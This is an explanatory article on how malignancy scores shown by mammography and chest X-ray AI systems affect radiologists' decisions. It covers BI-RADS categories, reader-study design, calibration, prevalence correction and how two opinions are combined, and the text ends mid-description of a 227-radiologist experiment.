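# Malignancy scores shown with AI classifications: how a number changes the weight radiologists give to machine advice

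## What a radiologist decides and what the AI displays

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for medical imaging analyse X-rays and other scans and display a result to the doctor who interprets them. One of their main uses is breast cancer screening, where the doctor is usually a radiologist reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Many of these systems display a score beside their classification, such as "malignant, 82". The score indicates how suspicious an image or a region of it is, and is not necessarily a probability. Researchers have often tested such systems on radiologists but have seldom varied the score alone, so when a radiologist follows the AI, it is hard to tell whether the score influenced the decision.

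### One mammogram

In an invented case, a 56-year-old woman without symptoms comes for routine screening, and a radiographer takes two views of each breast. The reader, meaning the person who interprets the images, first has to search them. The left breast has a small dense patch that is easy to overlook. Once the reader notices it, they have to judge whether it is a tumour, a harmless lump or normal tissue that overlaps in the picture. If the patch is a tumour, a reader who never saw it and a reader who thought it harmless have both missed the cancer, but the first needed help finding the patch and the second needed help judging it.

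Radiologists judge mammograms using a common vocabulary from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists the terms. For example, the margin of a mass may be circumscribed (sharply set off from surrounding tissue), indistinct, or spiculated (with lines radiating from the mass). The radiologist then assigns a category, and each final category has a likelihood of cancer and a recommended next step.

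| BI-RADS category | Likelihood of cancer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Incomplete | Not applicable | More imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
| 1: Negative; 2: Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A: Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 4B: Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Tissue diagnosis |
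| 4C: High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 5: Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |
| 6: Known malignancy | Not applicable | Treatment |

The most important threshold on this scale is 2 per cent, above which the recommendation changes from follow-up to tissue diagnosis, usually by needle biopsy. If something on the screen moves a reader's estimate from 20 to 60 per cent, the category changes from 4B to 4C, but the woman has a biopsy either way. A much smaller move, from 1 to 5 per cent, changes a follow-up appointment to a biopsy.

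In the invented case, the reader would probably choose category 0 and recall the woman for further views and an ultrasound, and might then settle on 4B and order the biopsy. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) report in *BI-RADS v2025* that the 2025 edition kept the structure of the categories but instructs radiologists not to use category 0 for a finding that already looks suspicious. Screening readers in other countries have less to decide. In the British programme, according to Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, two readers each decide only whether to recall the woman. Disagreements go to arbitration, as does every recall at some centres. Some experiments record a BI-RADS category, others a yes or no to recall, and others a rating from 0 to 100. A clear shift in the 100-point rating may not change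 the recall decision.

### Four layers on the same image

An AI system could mark this mammogram, for example by circling the patch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such software computer-assisted detection. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, describes the software's purpose as directing attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. A mark helps with the search but does not by itself show how worrying the patch is. Its shape can indicate the type of lesion. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a system that marks calcifications with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles.

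A classification is a categorical label, such as "malignant", "recall" or a suggested BI-RADS category, and it bears on the radiologist's judgement. US regulation treats software that characterises lesions as a separate device type. The rule, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves decisions about diagnosis and patient management to the clinician.

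The classification is usually based on the score. According to *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (2025), mammography systems commonly produce a score from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100, and a lesion counts as suspicious or not depending on a chosen threshold. Two studies of one commercial product, Lunit's Insight MMG, used different thresholds. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography* (2021), the software returned a negative result below a score of 10. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used a threshold of 40 for the whole examination, while the software still marked any region that scored 10 or more. A score of 25 was therefore positive in the earlier study, but in the later one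 it produced a mark on an examination that the AI did not flag.

The fourth layer is an explanation, which is anything the system displays to justify its output. It may be a heatmap (a colour overlay on the regions that most influenced the result), a list of features such as "irregular shape, indistinct margin", a set of similar past cases, or a sentence of text. The radiologist can compare the explanation with the image.

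One of these layers can be right while another is wrong for the same woman. Warren and colleagues examined 93 cases in which the AI had correctly recalled a woman with cancer and human arbitrators overruled it. Experts had recorded the cancer's true location in 84 of these cases, and the AI had failed to locate it correctly in 36 of those 84. An arbitrator who found nothing in the AI's box had a fair reason to reject the recall.

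The score adds a measure of degree to the other layers. With a threshold of 40, examinations scoring 41 and 99 receive the same flag, but their scores show the difference. The software in *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (2022) scores lesions from 1 to 10, and its predictions are more certain towards either end of the scale. AI confidence, the probability a system assigns to its own classification, can therefore be high when the score is low, as when a lesion scoring 1 is confidently classified as "benign".

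Showing a score is appealing because radiologists who see only a verdict have to trust the AI to the same extent every time. With a score, they could defer to the AI near the ends of the scale, where it is presumably right more often, and rely on their own reading in the middle. For this to work, the score has to track how often the AI is right, and radiologists have to know roughly how often they are right themselves on similar cases. The BI-RADS table adds to the appeal, because a score of 82 looks as if it belongs in category 4C. The 2021 microcalcification study relied on this resemblance when it raised the radiologists' category by one step whenever the AI's score exceeded 2 per cent, the threshold above which BI-RADS recommends biopsy. This rule makes sense only if a score of 2 means a 2 per cent chance of cancer, which few scores are designed to guarantee.

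*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who use AI on chest X-rays every day, and with 10 AI experts. Both groups regarded heatmaps and confidence levels as basic. One radiologist said, "I trust it more when it shows confidence levels." Another cared mainly about the heatmap and only a little about the number. One of the AI experts warned that a high confidence figure does not guarantee that the heatmap points to the right place. Interviews like these show what people want and believe they do, but they are poor evidence of how a number affects a diagnosis.

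### Terms for accuracy and influence

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test or a reader calls positive, so a reader who recalls 80 of 100 women with cancer has a sensitivity of 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test or reader calls negative, so a reader who clears 950 of 1,000 women without cancer has a specificity of 95 per cent. Recalling more women usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and recalling fewer does the opposite. Prevalence is the share of examined people who have the disease. If 3 in 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, the prevalence is 0.3 per cent.

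Reliance is the extent to which the reader's decision follows the AI. For example, a reader who meant to send the woman home but recalls her after seeing "malignant" has relied on the AI. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A radiologist may distrust a system and still follow it. One of their interviewees described colleagues who accept a wrong output because they are afraid to disagree with the AI.

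Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, as when a radiologist skims the right breast because the AI put no mark there. Anchoring occurs when a number or verdict that someone has already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. For example, a radiologist who would have put the chance of cancer at 30 per cent sees a score of 82 and writes 55 per cent. Anchoring can affect even a radiologist who checks everything carefully, and a score is an obvious anchor because it is a number.

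### How a reader study works

Most of the evidence on these effects comes from reader studies. Researchers collect old mammograms whose outcomes are known from biopsy or years of follow-up, and ask several readers to interpret them with and without AI. They then compare the readers' sensitivity and specificity with and without it. Many also compare the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case.

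Researchers have to decide when to show the AI's output. In a sequential design, the reader judges each case alone, then sees the output and may revise. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography* (2026) used this design with 40 Japanese cases, 21 of them malignant. The design suits the study of reliance particularly well because it records the reader's judgement just before and just after the advice. In its guidance, the FDA identifies two weaknesses. Readers spend extra time on each case, which might help them even without AI, and they may be careless in the first judgement because they know that help is coming. The FDA suggests withholding the AI's output on a random share of cases and not telling readers which cases these are until they have made their first judgement.

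In a cross-over design, readers see every case twice, in separate sessions, with the AI visible from the start in one of them. In the 2022 study of the 1-to-10 score, 12 radiologists read half the cases with AI and half without, then swapped four weeks later. This washout period lets readers forget the images, and four weeks is the minimum the FDA recommends. Because each session contains both conditions, fatigue or practice affects them equally. Some studies skip the swap, including *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (2025), in which all four readers worked without AI first and with AI six weeks later. The effect of the AI therefore can't be separated from any other change in how they read between the sessions.

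Earlier experiments reviewed in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) found that people also search an image differently depending on whether the AI comes first or second. Several of the Thai radiologists said they form their own impression, consult the AI and then go back to the film, and many wanted to control when the output appears. A cross-over study with the AI on screen from the start tests a different practice from forming an impression first.

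Finally, some experimenters give wrong advice on purpose. A good AI makes too few errors on 40 or 100 cases for anyone to measure overreliance, so the experimenters replace its output on selected cases with a false one. This raises the error rate above what any hospital would tolerate, and readers who notice may become warier than they would be at work.

### Why enriched case sets limit the conclusions

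Nearly all these studies use enriched sets, in which cancer is far more common than in a clinic, because at 3 cancers per 1,000 women, a study with 100 cancers would otherwise need more than 33,000 mammograms. But readers behave differently when cancer is common.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of an American hospital over nine months, slowly enough to keep prevalence near 1 per cent. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session, where prevalence was 50 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that no patient's care depended on the laboratory readings, but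 one would expect that to make readers less careful and so miss more cancers.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw a similar shift and then added AI. Their set held 758 mammograms, half with cancer. In the original Swedish screening, radiologists had reached a sensitivity of 61 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent on these images. The study's readers, who did not know the proportion of cancers, reached 81 and 67 per cent without AI. Some of that difference may come from their having no earlier mammograms for comparison. With AI, six weeks later, their sensitivity fell to 75 per cent and their specificity rose to 86 per cent. Across the two reading positions, readers changed from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive 6 times. When readers already recall half the women, an AI can do little except lower their suspicion. In a clinic, where readers recall few women, the same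 display might mostly raise it. Because the AI condition combined marks, scores and a flag, the study cannot show which of these changed the readers' decisions.

Enrichment also changes how often a radiologist would be right to follow the AI. In this set, 95 per cent of the AI's flags were correct. If only 3 in 1,000 women had cancer, about 5 per cent would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Radiologists who habitually defer to high scores could therefore do very well in the laboratory but raise mostly false alarms in practice.

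Warren and colleagues avoided the problem by using a representative sample of 50,000 British women. In that sample, only 18 per cent of final recalls without AI, and 20 per cent with it, were cancer. But their study tested AI as a replacement for the second reader and did not vary the score, so evidence on the score's effect has to come from smaller, enriched experiments. In these experiments, comparisons between readers who saw a score and readers who did not are more reliable than the absolute figures, though even the comparisons may differ where cancer is rare.

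### The question in two parts

Showing a malignancy score raises the questions of whether it changes how far radiologists move towards the AI's classification, and whether that change is larger when the AI is right than when it is wrong. A study that reports only average accuracy can easily answer the first question and seem to have answered the second.

Suppose a reader and an AI disagree about recall in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them. Without a score, the reader defers to the AI in half the disagreements, regardless of who is right. This corrects 35 errors and overturns 15 correct judgements, for a net gain of 20. If adding a score only makes the AI more persuasive, so that the reader defers in 70 per cent of the disagreements, the reader corrects 49 errors and overturns 21 correct judgements. The net gain rises to 28, although the reader is no better at telling good advice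 from bad. A reader who used the score to tell them apart might defer in 80 per cent of the cases where the AI is right and 30 per cent of those where it is wrong, for a net gain of 47. The difference between these two readers matters most when the AI is weak. If the AI were right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements, a score that only made it more persuasive would increase the net loss from 10 cases to 14.

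## What the number means and why 80 is rarely 80 per cent

A score can help a radiologist tell good advice from bad only if it has a definite meaning. For most commercial systems, it is unknown whether "Malignant, 82" can be read as an 82 per cent chance of cancer, although it looks like one. In screening, where perhaps 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, very few could have a probability that high.

### From network output to screen

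The software feeds the pixels of each view to a neural network, a program that developers tune on many past images with known outcomes. The network computes a number between 0 and 1 for each region that resembles cancer. Suppose it computes 0.64 in one view and 0.82 in the other for the dense patch in the invented patient's left breast.

According to Park and Hwang (2024), in *Caveats in Using Abnormality/Probability Scores from Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the system usually compares the number with its threshold, then displays it as it is or converts it to a more convenient range, often a percentage. Writing 0.82 as 82 per cent adds no information, but it makes the output look like a probability.

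The software may also have to give the whole examination one score, often the highest of the individual scores. FxMammo, the system that Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) tested in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, scores each view from 0 to 100 per cent and gives the woman the highest score. Under that rule, the patient with scores of 64 and 82 gets an 82.

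Using the highest region score as the woman's overall score would distort even good probabilities. If two separate regions each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being cancer, the woman's chance of having at least one cancer would be 36 per cent, but her score would be 20. With two views of the same patch, the score tends to be too high instead, because the higher of two imperfect estimates is more likely to be an overestimate.

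Some systems also sort the scores into bands. In the eye-tracking study that RSNA describes, an examination's band depended on its highest region score: "low risk" below 40, "intermediate" from 40 to 59, "medium-high" from 60 to 79 and "very high" from 80 up. The patient's 82 falls in the top band, but the label does not show what share of women in that band have cancer.

### What four products display

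| Output | Scale | Probability, rank or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Transpara, each region | 1 to 100 | Neither: a higher score means more suspicion |
| Transpara, whole examination | 1 to 10 | Rank among mammograms without cancer |
| MammoScreen, each lesion | 1 to 10 | Neither: suspicion and certainty share one scale |
| FxMammo, each view | 0 to 100 per cent | Neither, unless someone shows that it is calibrated |
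| Insight MMG, each lesion | Percentage | Neither, unless someone shows that it is calibrated |

In 2024 the FDA cleared version 2.1.0 of Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The clearance summary (FDA, 2024) describes the region scores as "indicating the likelihood that cancer is present", which could lead a reader to take 80 as 80 per cent. But the main performance figures, an AUC of 0.960 on standard mammograms and the sensitivity at several fixed levels of specificity, depend only on how the software ranks the cases. They would stay the same if the company halved every score.

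The examination score has a clearer definition. According to the summary for an earlier version, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, the company set the scale so that about 10 per cent of mammograms without cancer fall in each of the ten categories. A score of 10 means the examination looks more suspicious than about 90 per cent of cancer-free ones. Among 1,000 women of whom 6 have cancer, about 99 healthy women would score 10. Even if all six women with cancer also scored 10, fewer than 6 per cent of the women with that score would have cancer.

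MammoScreen, the French system, scores lesions from 1 to 10. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, a score of 6 meant that the software could not classify the lesion as benign or suspicious. The study gives no probability for any score. Its radiologists used a separate 100-point scale that is just as easy to misread. Scores from 41 to 60 stood for BI-RADS 3 and scores from 61 to 80 for BI-RADS 4, so a score of 60 meant at most a 2 per cent chance of cancer.

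FxMammo and Insight MMG both display percentages. Goh and colleagues set the reference cutoff for FxMammo with the Youden index, which picks the threshold where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is largest. This method works on any ordered scale, so the percentages need not be probabilities. For Insight MMG, *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography* calls the output a "malignancy rate" and illustrates it with a 64-year-old woman whose calcifications were graded 4A by radiologists and scored 92 per cent by the software. Read as a probability of cancer, 92 per cent belongs in category 4C, but the study's rule of moving up one step put the finding in 4B, where the likelihood is at most 50 per cent. Biopsy showed ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts. Suspicion was warranted,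 but one case can't show whether 92 of 100 lesions with that score are malignant.

A radiologist may use several of these scales in one day. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, add that a scale can change within a single product, since an image that scored 3 before a software update may score 2 after it. A radiologist who has learned from experience what a 3 usually means would then have to relearn it, and might not know that the software had changed.

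### Calibration and discrimination

Software can be very good at finding cancer and still display misleading percentages, because these depend on different properties of the score. Let S be the score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let D be 1 if the woman has cancer and 0 if she does not. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

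P(D = 1 | S = s) = s.

Of 100 women who score 0.30, about 30 then have cancer. Discrimination is how well the scores rank diseased cases above healthy ones, and its usual measure is

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀),

where S₁ and S₀ are the scores of randomly chosen women with and without cancer, and a tie counts as half. An AUC of 1 means that every woman with cancer scores higher than every woman without, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

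Suppose a system reads the mammograms of 1,000 women, 6 of whom have cancer. It gives those six a score of 0.90 and the other 994 a score of 0.80. Its AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.85 would separate the two groups without error. But if the scores were probabilities, we would expect about 800 cancers, and none of the women who scored 0.80 has the disease. A system that gives every woman a score of 0.006 is calibrated for this group, but its AUC is 0.5 and it is useless for deciding whom to recall.

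FDA scientists Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016) explain in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* that any conversion that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged. Rescaling arbitrary scores to run from 0 to 1 is one such conversion, and it does not turn them into probabilities. They also correct an older belief that a model has to sacrifice discrimination to gain calibration, which rested on a proof that a perfectly calibrated model can't exceed an AUC of 0.83. The proof assumed that scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. Calibrated scores spread that way would average 0.5, so half the population would have the disease.

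Clinics can use the same reasoning to check their scores, because the average of calibrated scores must equal the prevalence. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, at most 7.5 in 1,000 can score 0.80 or higher, since 7.5 women at 80 per cent already account for all six expected cancers. If a screening clinic sees such scores noticeably more often, it can conclude without waiting for biopsy results that they are not probabilities for its own patients.

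Developers can repair calibration without harming discrimination. They fit a curve that rises with the score to cases with known outcomes, then replace each score with the curve's value at that point, which estimates the share of cases with that score that had the disease. Chen and colleagues did this for software that detects lung nodules on CT scans, using 360 nodules and 2,314 regions that only resembled them. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the resulting probabilities averaged between 2.6 and 5.5 percentage points wide, depending on the method. In their simulations, a few hundred cases gave intervals roughly 10 to 15 points wide, and they recommend showing the interval with the estimate. Hwang, Kim and colleagues found that a model for chest X-rays tended to overestimate the likelihood of an abnormality. A simple recalibration improved the estimates and preserved discrimination.

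The correction may not hold when the software is used at another hospital. Park and Hwang point out that differences between hospitals in patients, measurements and practice usually damage calibration more than discrimination. They note that researchers and regulators have given calibration little attention. A manufacturer can therefore report an excellent AUC from several countries even though an 80 means something different in each.

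### Correcting for prevalence

One of these differences, the prevalence of cancer, has an exact correction, which is easiest to state in odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a woman has cancer given her score are the odds before anyone saw the score, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more common the score is among women with cancer than among women without. If the clinic's women with cancer resemble those in the calibration set, and the same holds for the women without cancer, the likelihood ratio is the same in both places and only the starting odds differ. To move a score from a set with prevalence p to a clinic with prevalence p′, one therefore swaps the starting odds:

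new odds = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)].

If a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated on a set in which half the women have cancer, it raises the odds of cancer from 1 (0.5/0.5) to 4 (0.8/0.2). In a clinic where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the starting odds are 0.006/0.994, or about 0.00604. Multiplying these by 4 gives odds of about 0.024, a probability of about 2.4 per cent.

| Score, calibrated with 50% cancers | With 20% cancers | With 3% cancers | With 0.6% cancers |
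|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 37% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 75% | 37% |

At the screening clinic, a woman would have an 80 per cent chance of cancer only if her score were about 0.9985. A score of 0.77 corresponds to a 2.0 per cent chance, the BI-RADS threshold for biopsy. The corrected figure for a score of 80 is therefore small, but still above the biopsy threshold.

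A verdict such as "elevated" risk is also less often correct when cancer is rarer, as were the flags in the Swedish reader study. The figures for Transpara's test set of standard mammograms imply that about 80 per cent of its "elevated" results were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 14 per cent would be correct among women with 6 cancers per 1,000.

The formula needs a calibrated score, so applying it to an arbitrary 80 produces another arbitrary number. It also fails if the cases in the calibration set differ in kind from those in the clinic. For example, if the cancer-free women in the set all had suspicious lumps that went to biopsy, they will get high scores more often than cancer-free women at a screening clinic. The corrected probability of cancer for a high score will then be too low. If the cancers in the set are unusually large and obvious, it will be too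 high.

The prevalence of the whole clinic is not always the right starting point either. Park and Hwang observe that the same score implies a higher probability of malignancy for a patient already at higher risk. If the invented patient had come with a lump she could feel, her score of 82 would imply a higher probability than it would for a woman without symptoms.

### An early proposal to rescale the display

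Researchers at the University of Chicago recognised the problem in *Prevalence-modified Estimation of Computer-determined Probabilities of Malignancy for CAD* (Horsch, 2003), which described a workstation for diagnosing breast lesions that displayed two probabilities of malignancy. One came from a classifier trained on mammograms, 55 per cent of them with cancer, and the other from one trained on ultrasound images, 19 per cent of them with cancer. If a lesion's appearance favoured neither cancer nor a benign lesion, calibrated classifiers would give it 55 per cent on mammography and 19 per cent on ultrasound, and a radiologist might mistake the difference for a disagreement about the lesion.

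Horsch proposed displaying a single kind of number, a probability adjusted to the prevalence that suited the user. To find that prevalence, she asked a radiologist to estimate the probability of malignancy for 97 lesions in each database, then found the prevalence that brought the computer's estimates closest to the radiologist's. This was 46 per cent for the mammograms and 51 per cent for the ultrasound images. After the adjustment, the correlation between the two sets of estimates rose from 0.48 to 0.73 for mammograms and from 0.47 to 0.75 for ultrasound.

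This is weak evidence for the display, because the correlation measures agreement with only one radiologist, who may have been wrong. The size of the increase for mammograms is also puzzling, since moving the prevalence from 55 to 46 per cent changes the individual probabilities only modestly.

Horsch, Giger and colleagues (2010) patented a way to adjust the computer's estimate for prevalence in *Method, System, and Medium for Prevalence-Based Computerized Analysis of Medical Images*. They wrote that an unadjusted estimate "may be confusing to a radiologist because it reflects the computer's prevalence". The adjusted number could reflect either the known prevalence in a practice or the "internal prevalence" that the system infers from a radiologist's own ratings, and the two could produce very different numbers. A number fitted to the radiologist's habits would feel familiar, but if the radiologist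 overestimates risk, the computer's figures would move towards the same error.

In *Prevalence Scaling* (2008), Horsch, Giger and Metz focused on clinical prevalence and suggested letting each user adjust the output to the prevalence relevant to them. They put the prevalence of cancer among women in diagnostic work-up at about 3 per cent, against 10 to 30 per cent in many studies that tested such systems on biopsied lesions. On the scale for 50 per cent prevalence, the ultrasound classifier with a threshold of 0.40 detected 90 per cent of the cancers in its training database and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the other lesions. Rescaled to 3 per cent prevalence, the same threshold became 0.020. A threshold that looked like a 40 per cent chance of cancer was therefore a 2 per cent chance, which matched the BI-RADS threshold for biopsy.

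The rescaled number is less misleading but not obviously easier to use. In a screening clinic, almost every score would be in the low single digits, and a radiologist might dismiss a score of 2.4 that deserves attention. Horsch, Giger and Metz left the effect on radiologists for later experiments to test.

### Three readings of "80 per cent"

Even a correctly calculated percentage can mean different things. If a display shows "80%" beside a circled patch, the radiologist may take it as the probability of cancer, meaning that 80 of 100 women with this score have the disease. This is the only interpretation that radiologists can compare directly with the BI-RADS table.

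The number may instead be the AI's confidence in its verdict. Confidence of 80 per cent means an 80 per cent chance of cancer if the verdict is "malignant", but a 20 per cent chance if it is "benign", which is still far above the threshold for biopsy. Confidence is especially awkward to display when cancer is rare. A system that sensibly flags every woman whose chance of cancer exceeds 2 per cent would have to label a woman with a 2.4 per cent chance "malignant, 2.4%", and a radiologist might think the software was contradicting itself.

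Park and Hwang distinguish both of these from the uncertainty of the estimate. A model may compute a 90 per cent probability of disease for an image without enough information to make that figure reliable, for instance because its training data included few similar cases. They warn that the 77 per cent on one commercial display is neither the probability of disease nor the certainty of the diagnosis. When they wrote, the products radiologists use did not yet include methods for measuring this uncertainty.

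The 80 may instead be a rank, meaning the examination looks more suspicious than 80 per cent of past ones. If those were ordinary screening examinations with 6 cancers per 1,000, the 200 most suspicious of every 1,000 would contain at most 6 cancers. A woman at the 80th percentile would have at most a 3 per cent chance of cancer. The same rank among biopsied lesions would be much more worrying, so the radiologist needs to know which past cases the software used for comparison.

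*Computerized Decision Support for Bladder Cancer Treatment Response Assessment in CT Urography* (2022) dealt with this by showing readers how past cases had scored. Its software scored treated bladder cancers from 1 to 10, where a high score meant the tumour had probably gone. Readers saw two curves beside the score, one for past cancers that had disappeared and one for those that had not. Both curves enclosed the same area, so the ratio of their heights at a given score estimates the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on how many patients in the set had responded.

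Descriptions of these products often mix different meanings of the score. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, a guide for patients and doctors updated in 2026, calls it "the relative confidence of cancer at a given site". "Relative" suggests a rank, "confidence" suggests certainty about a verdict, and "of cancer" suggests a probability of disease. Other percentages may be shown as well. One lung nodule study displayed positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV), and Bernstein and colleagues want to show the false discovery rate (FDR) and false omission rate (FOR) with each score. These percentages describe all the cases on one side of a threshold. If scores of 60 and above have a PPV of 80 per cent, the chance of cancer at a score of exactly 60 can be much lower.

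## How a reader should weigh a score, and how radiologists do

Suppose a display does show a true probability of cancer for the clinic's own patients. The radiologist's own estimate will often differ from it. Probability theory gives a rule for combining the two, and the result can be one that few people would guess.

### The rule for two opinions

In a clinic where 10 per cent of the women examined have cancer, an AI gives one woman a 60 per cent probability of cancer. The radiologist, who has not seen that figure, estimates 20 per cent. Both are well calibrated. The correct combined estimate can be about 77 per cent, higher than either one alone, so a compromise such as 40 per cent could be much too low.

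It is higher because both opinions are evidence of cancer. Before anyone looked at the mammogram, the woman's probability was 10 per cent. The radiologist's reading doubled it and the AI's multiplied it by six, each starting from the same 10 per cent. Someone who knows both results should be more worried than someone who knows only one. In odds, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the AI × likelihood ratio of the reader.

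The prior odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. The AI's 60 per cent means odds of 1.5, and dividing by the prior odds gives a likelihood ratio of 13.5. The reader's 20 per cent means odds of 0.25 and a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of 3.375, a probability of 77 per cent. A shortcut is to multiply the two opinions' odds and divide by the prior odds. The division is needed because each opinion already includes the prevalence, which should count only once.

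The same two opinions can therefore lead to very different conclusions, depending on the prevalence of cancer. If half the women in the clinic had cancer, the reader's 20 per cent would be evidence against cancer, and the combined probability would be 27 per cent. At a screening prevalence of 0.6 per cent, the combined probability would be 98 per cent. Hardly anyone can do this calculation in their head during a reading session, and a radiologist who could would also need to know the right prevalence.

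### When both respond to the same features

The rule is valid only if the errors of the AI and the reader are independent given the truth. This means the reader's estimate must not help predict the AI's score, either among women with cancer or among women without it. That condition is hard to meet because the AI and the reader assess the same image. If an indistinct margin raised both the reader's estimate and the AI's score, multiplying the likelihood ratios counts the margin twice.

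The correct version replaces the AI's likelihood ratio with one calculated only among women to whom the reader would give the same estimate. Suppose that among the women this reader puts at 20 per cent, 40 per cent of those with cancer and 10 per cent of those without get an AI score near 60. The likelihood ratio is then 4 instead of 13.5, and the combined probability is 50 per cent. If the AI had used only information the reader had already taken into account, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20 per cent.

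Overlap between what the reader and the AI detect can even reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose the reader puts the probability of cancer at 80 per cent. Most cancers that look this obvious get an AI score above 90, so a 60 is lower than expected for a cancer. If 5 per cent of the women with cancer in this group and 15 per cent of those without it score near 60, the likelihood ratio is one third, and the probability should fall from 80 to 57 per cent. A reader who treated the AI score as independent of their own reading would instead raise the probability to 98 per cent.

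The overlap between AI and radiologist errors may differ between tasks. For mammography, Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a comparison by Shahrvini and colleagues in which AI and radiologists each produced false positives on 10 per cent of examinations, with an overlap of 13 per cent. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10 per cent of each one's false positives, or about 5 per cent of all the examinations that either wrongly flagged. By either measure, the overlap is a little more than chance would produce but far from complete. Evidence from chest X-rays suggests that AI and radiologist errors are much more strongly related there.

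### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice usually measure its influence with a simpler quantity, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

A reader who starts at 20, sees an AI score of 60 and finishes at 40 has moved halfway to the AI's score, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the reader ignores the AI and 1 if the reader adopts its score. This measure works for any sequential experiment that records numerical estimates.

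The measure has serious gaps, though. A reader who followed the combination rule from 20 to 77 would have a weight of 1.43, which looks like a mistake on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1. If the reader and the AI both say 60, the denominator is zero, so the measure is undefined, although two independent opinions of 60 should raise the probability to 95 per cent in the example clinic. When the two nearly agree, a change of a point or two can produce an absurdly large weight.

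The measure also counts all percentage points equally, although crossing the 2 per cent biopsy threshold matters far more to the woman than a move from 41 to 45 per cent. An average weight combines responses to good and bad advice unless the researchers calculate it separately for each.

### What 227 radiologists did with an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists with the combination rule. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. Besides the X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. For each possible finding, they used a slider to set the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, decided whether to recommend treatment or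 follow-up.

The AI's advice was essentially just a probability for each finding. Beforehand, participants saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and figures for its accuracy, and answered a question about the meaning of an 80 per cent prediction. The experiment can show how radiologists weigh a score when it is the only advice they get. It can't show what a score adds to a classification, because the control condition had no AI.

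The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition. This meant they had no earlier reading to remember, but also that no one read the same patient both with and without AI. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, the remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The three designs gave similar results on average.

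The main results came from two broad findings, airspace opacity (an area of lung that looks white instead of dark) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. To judge accuracy, the researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai and counted a finding as present if the average exceeded 50 per cent.

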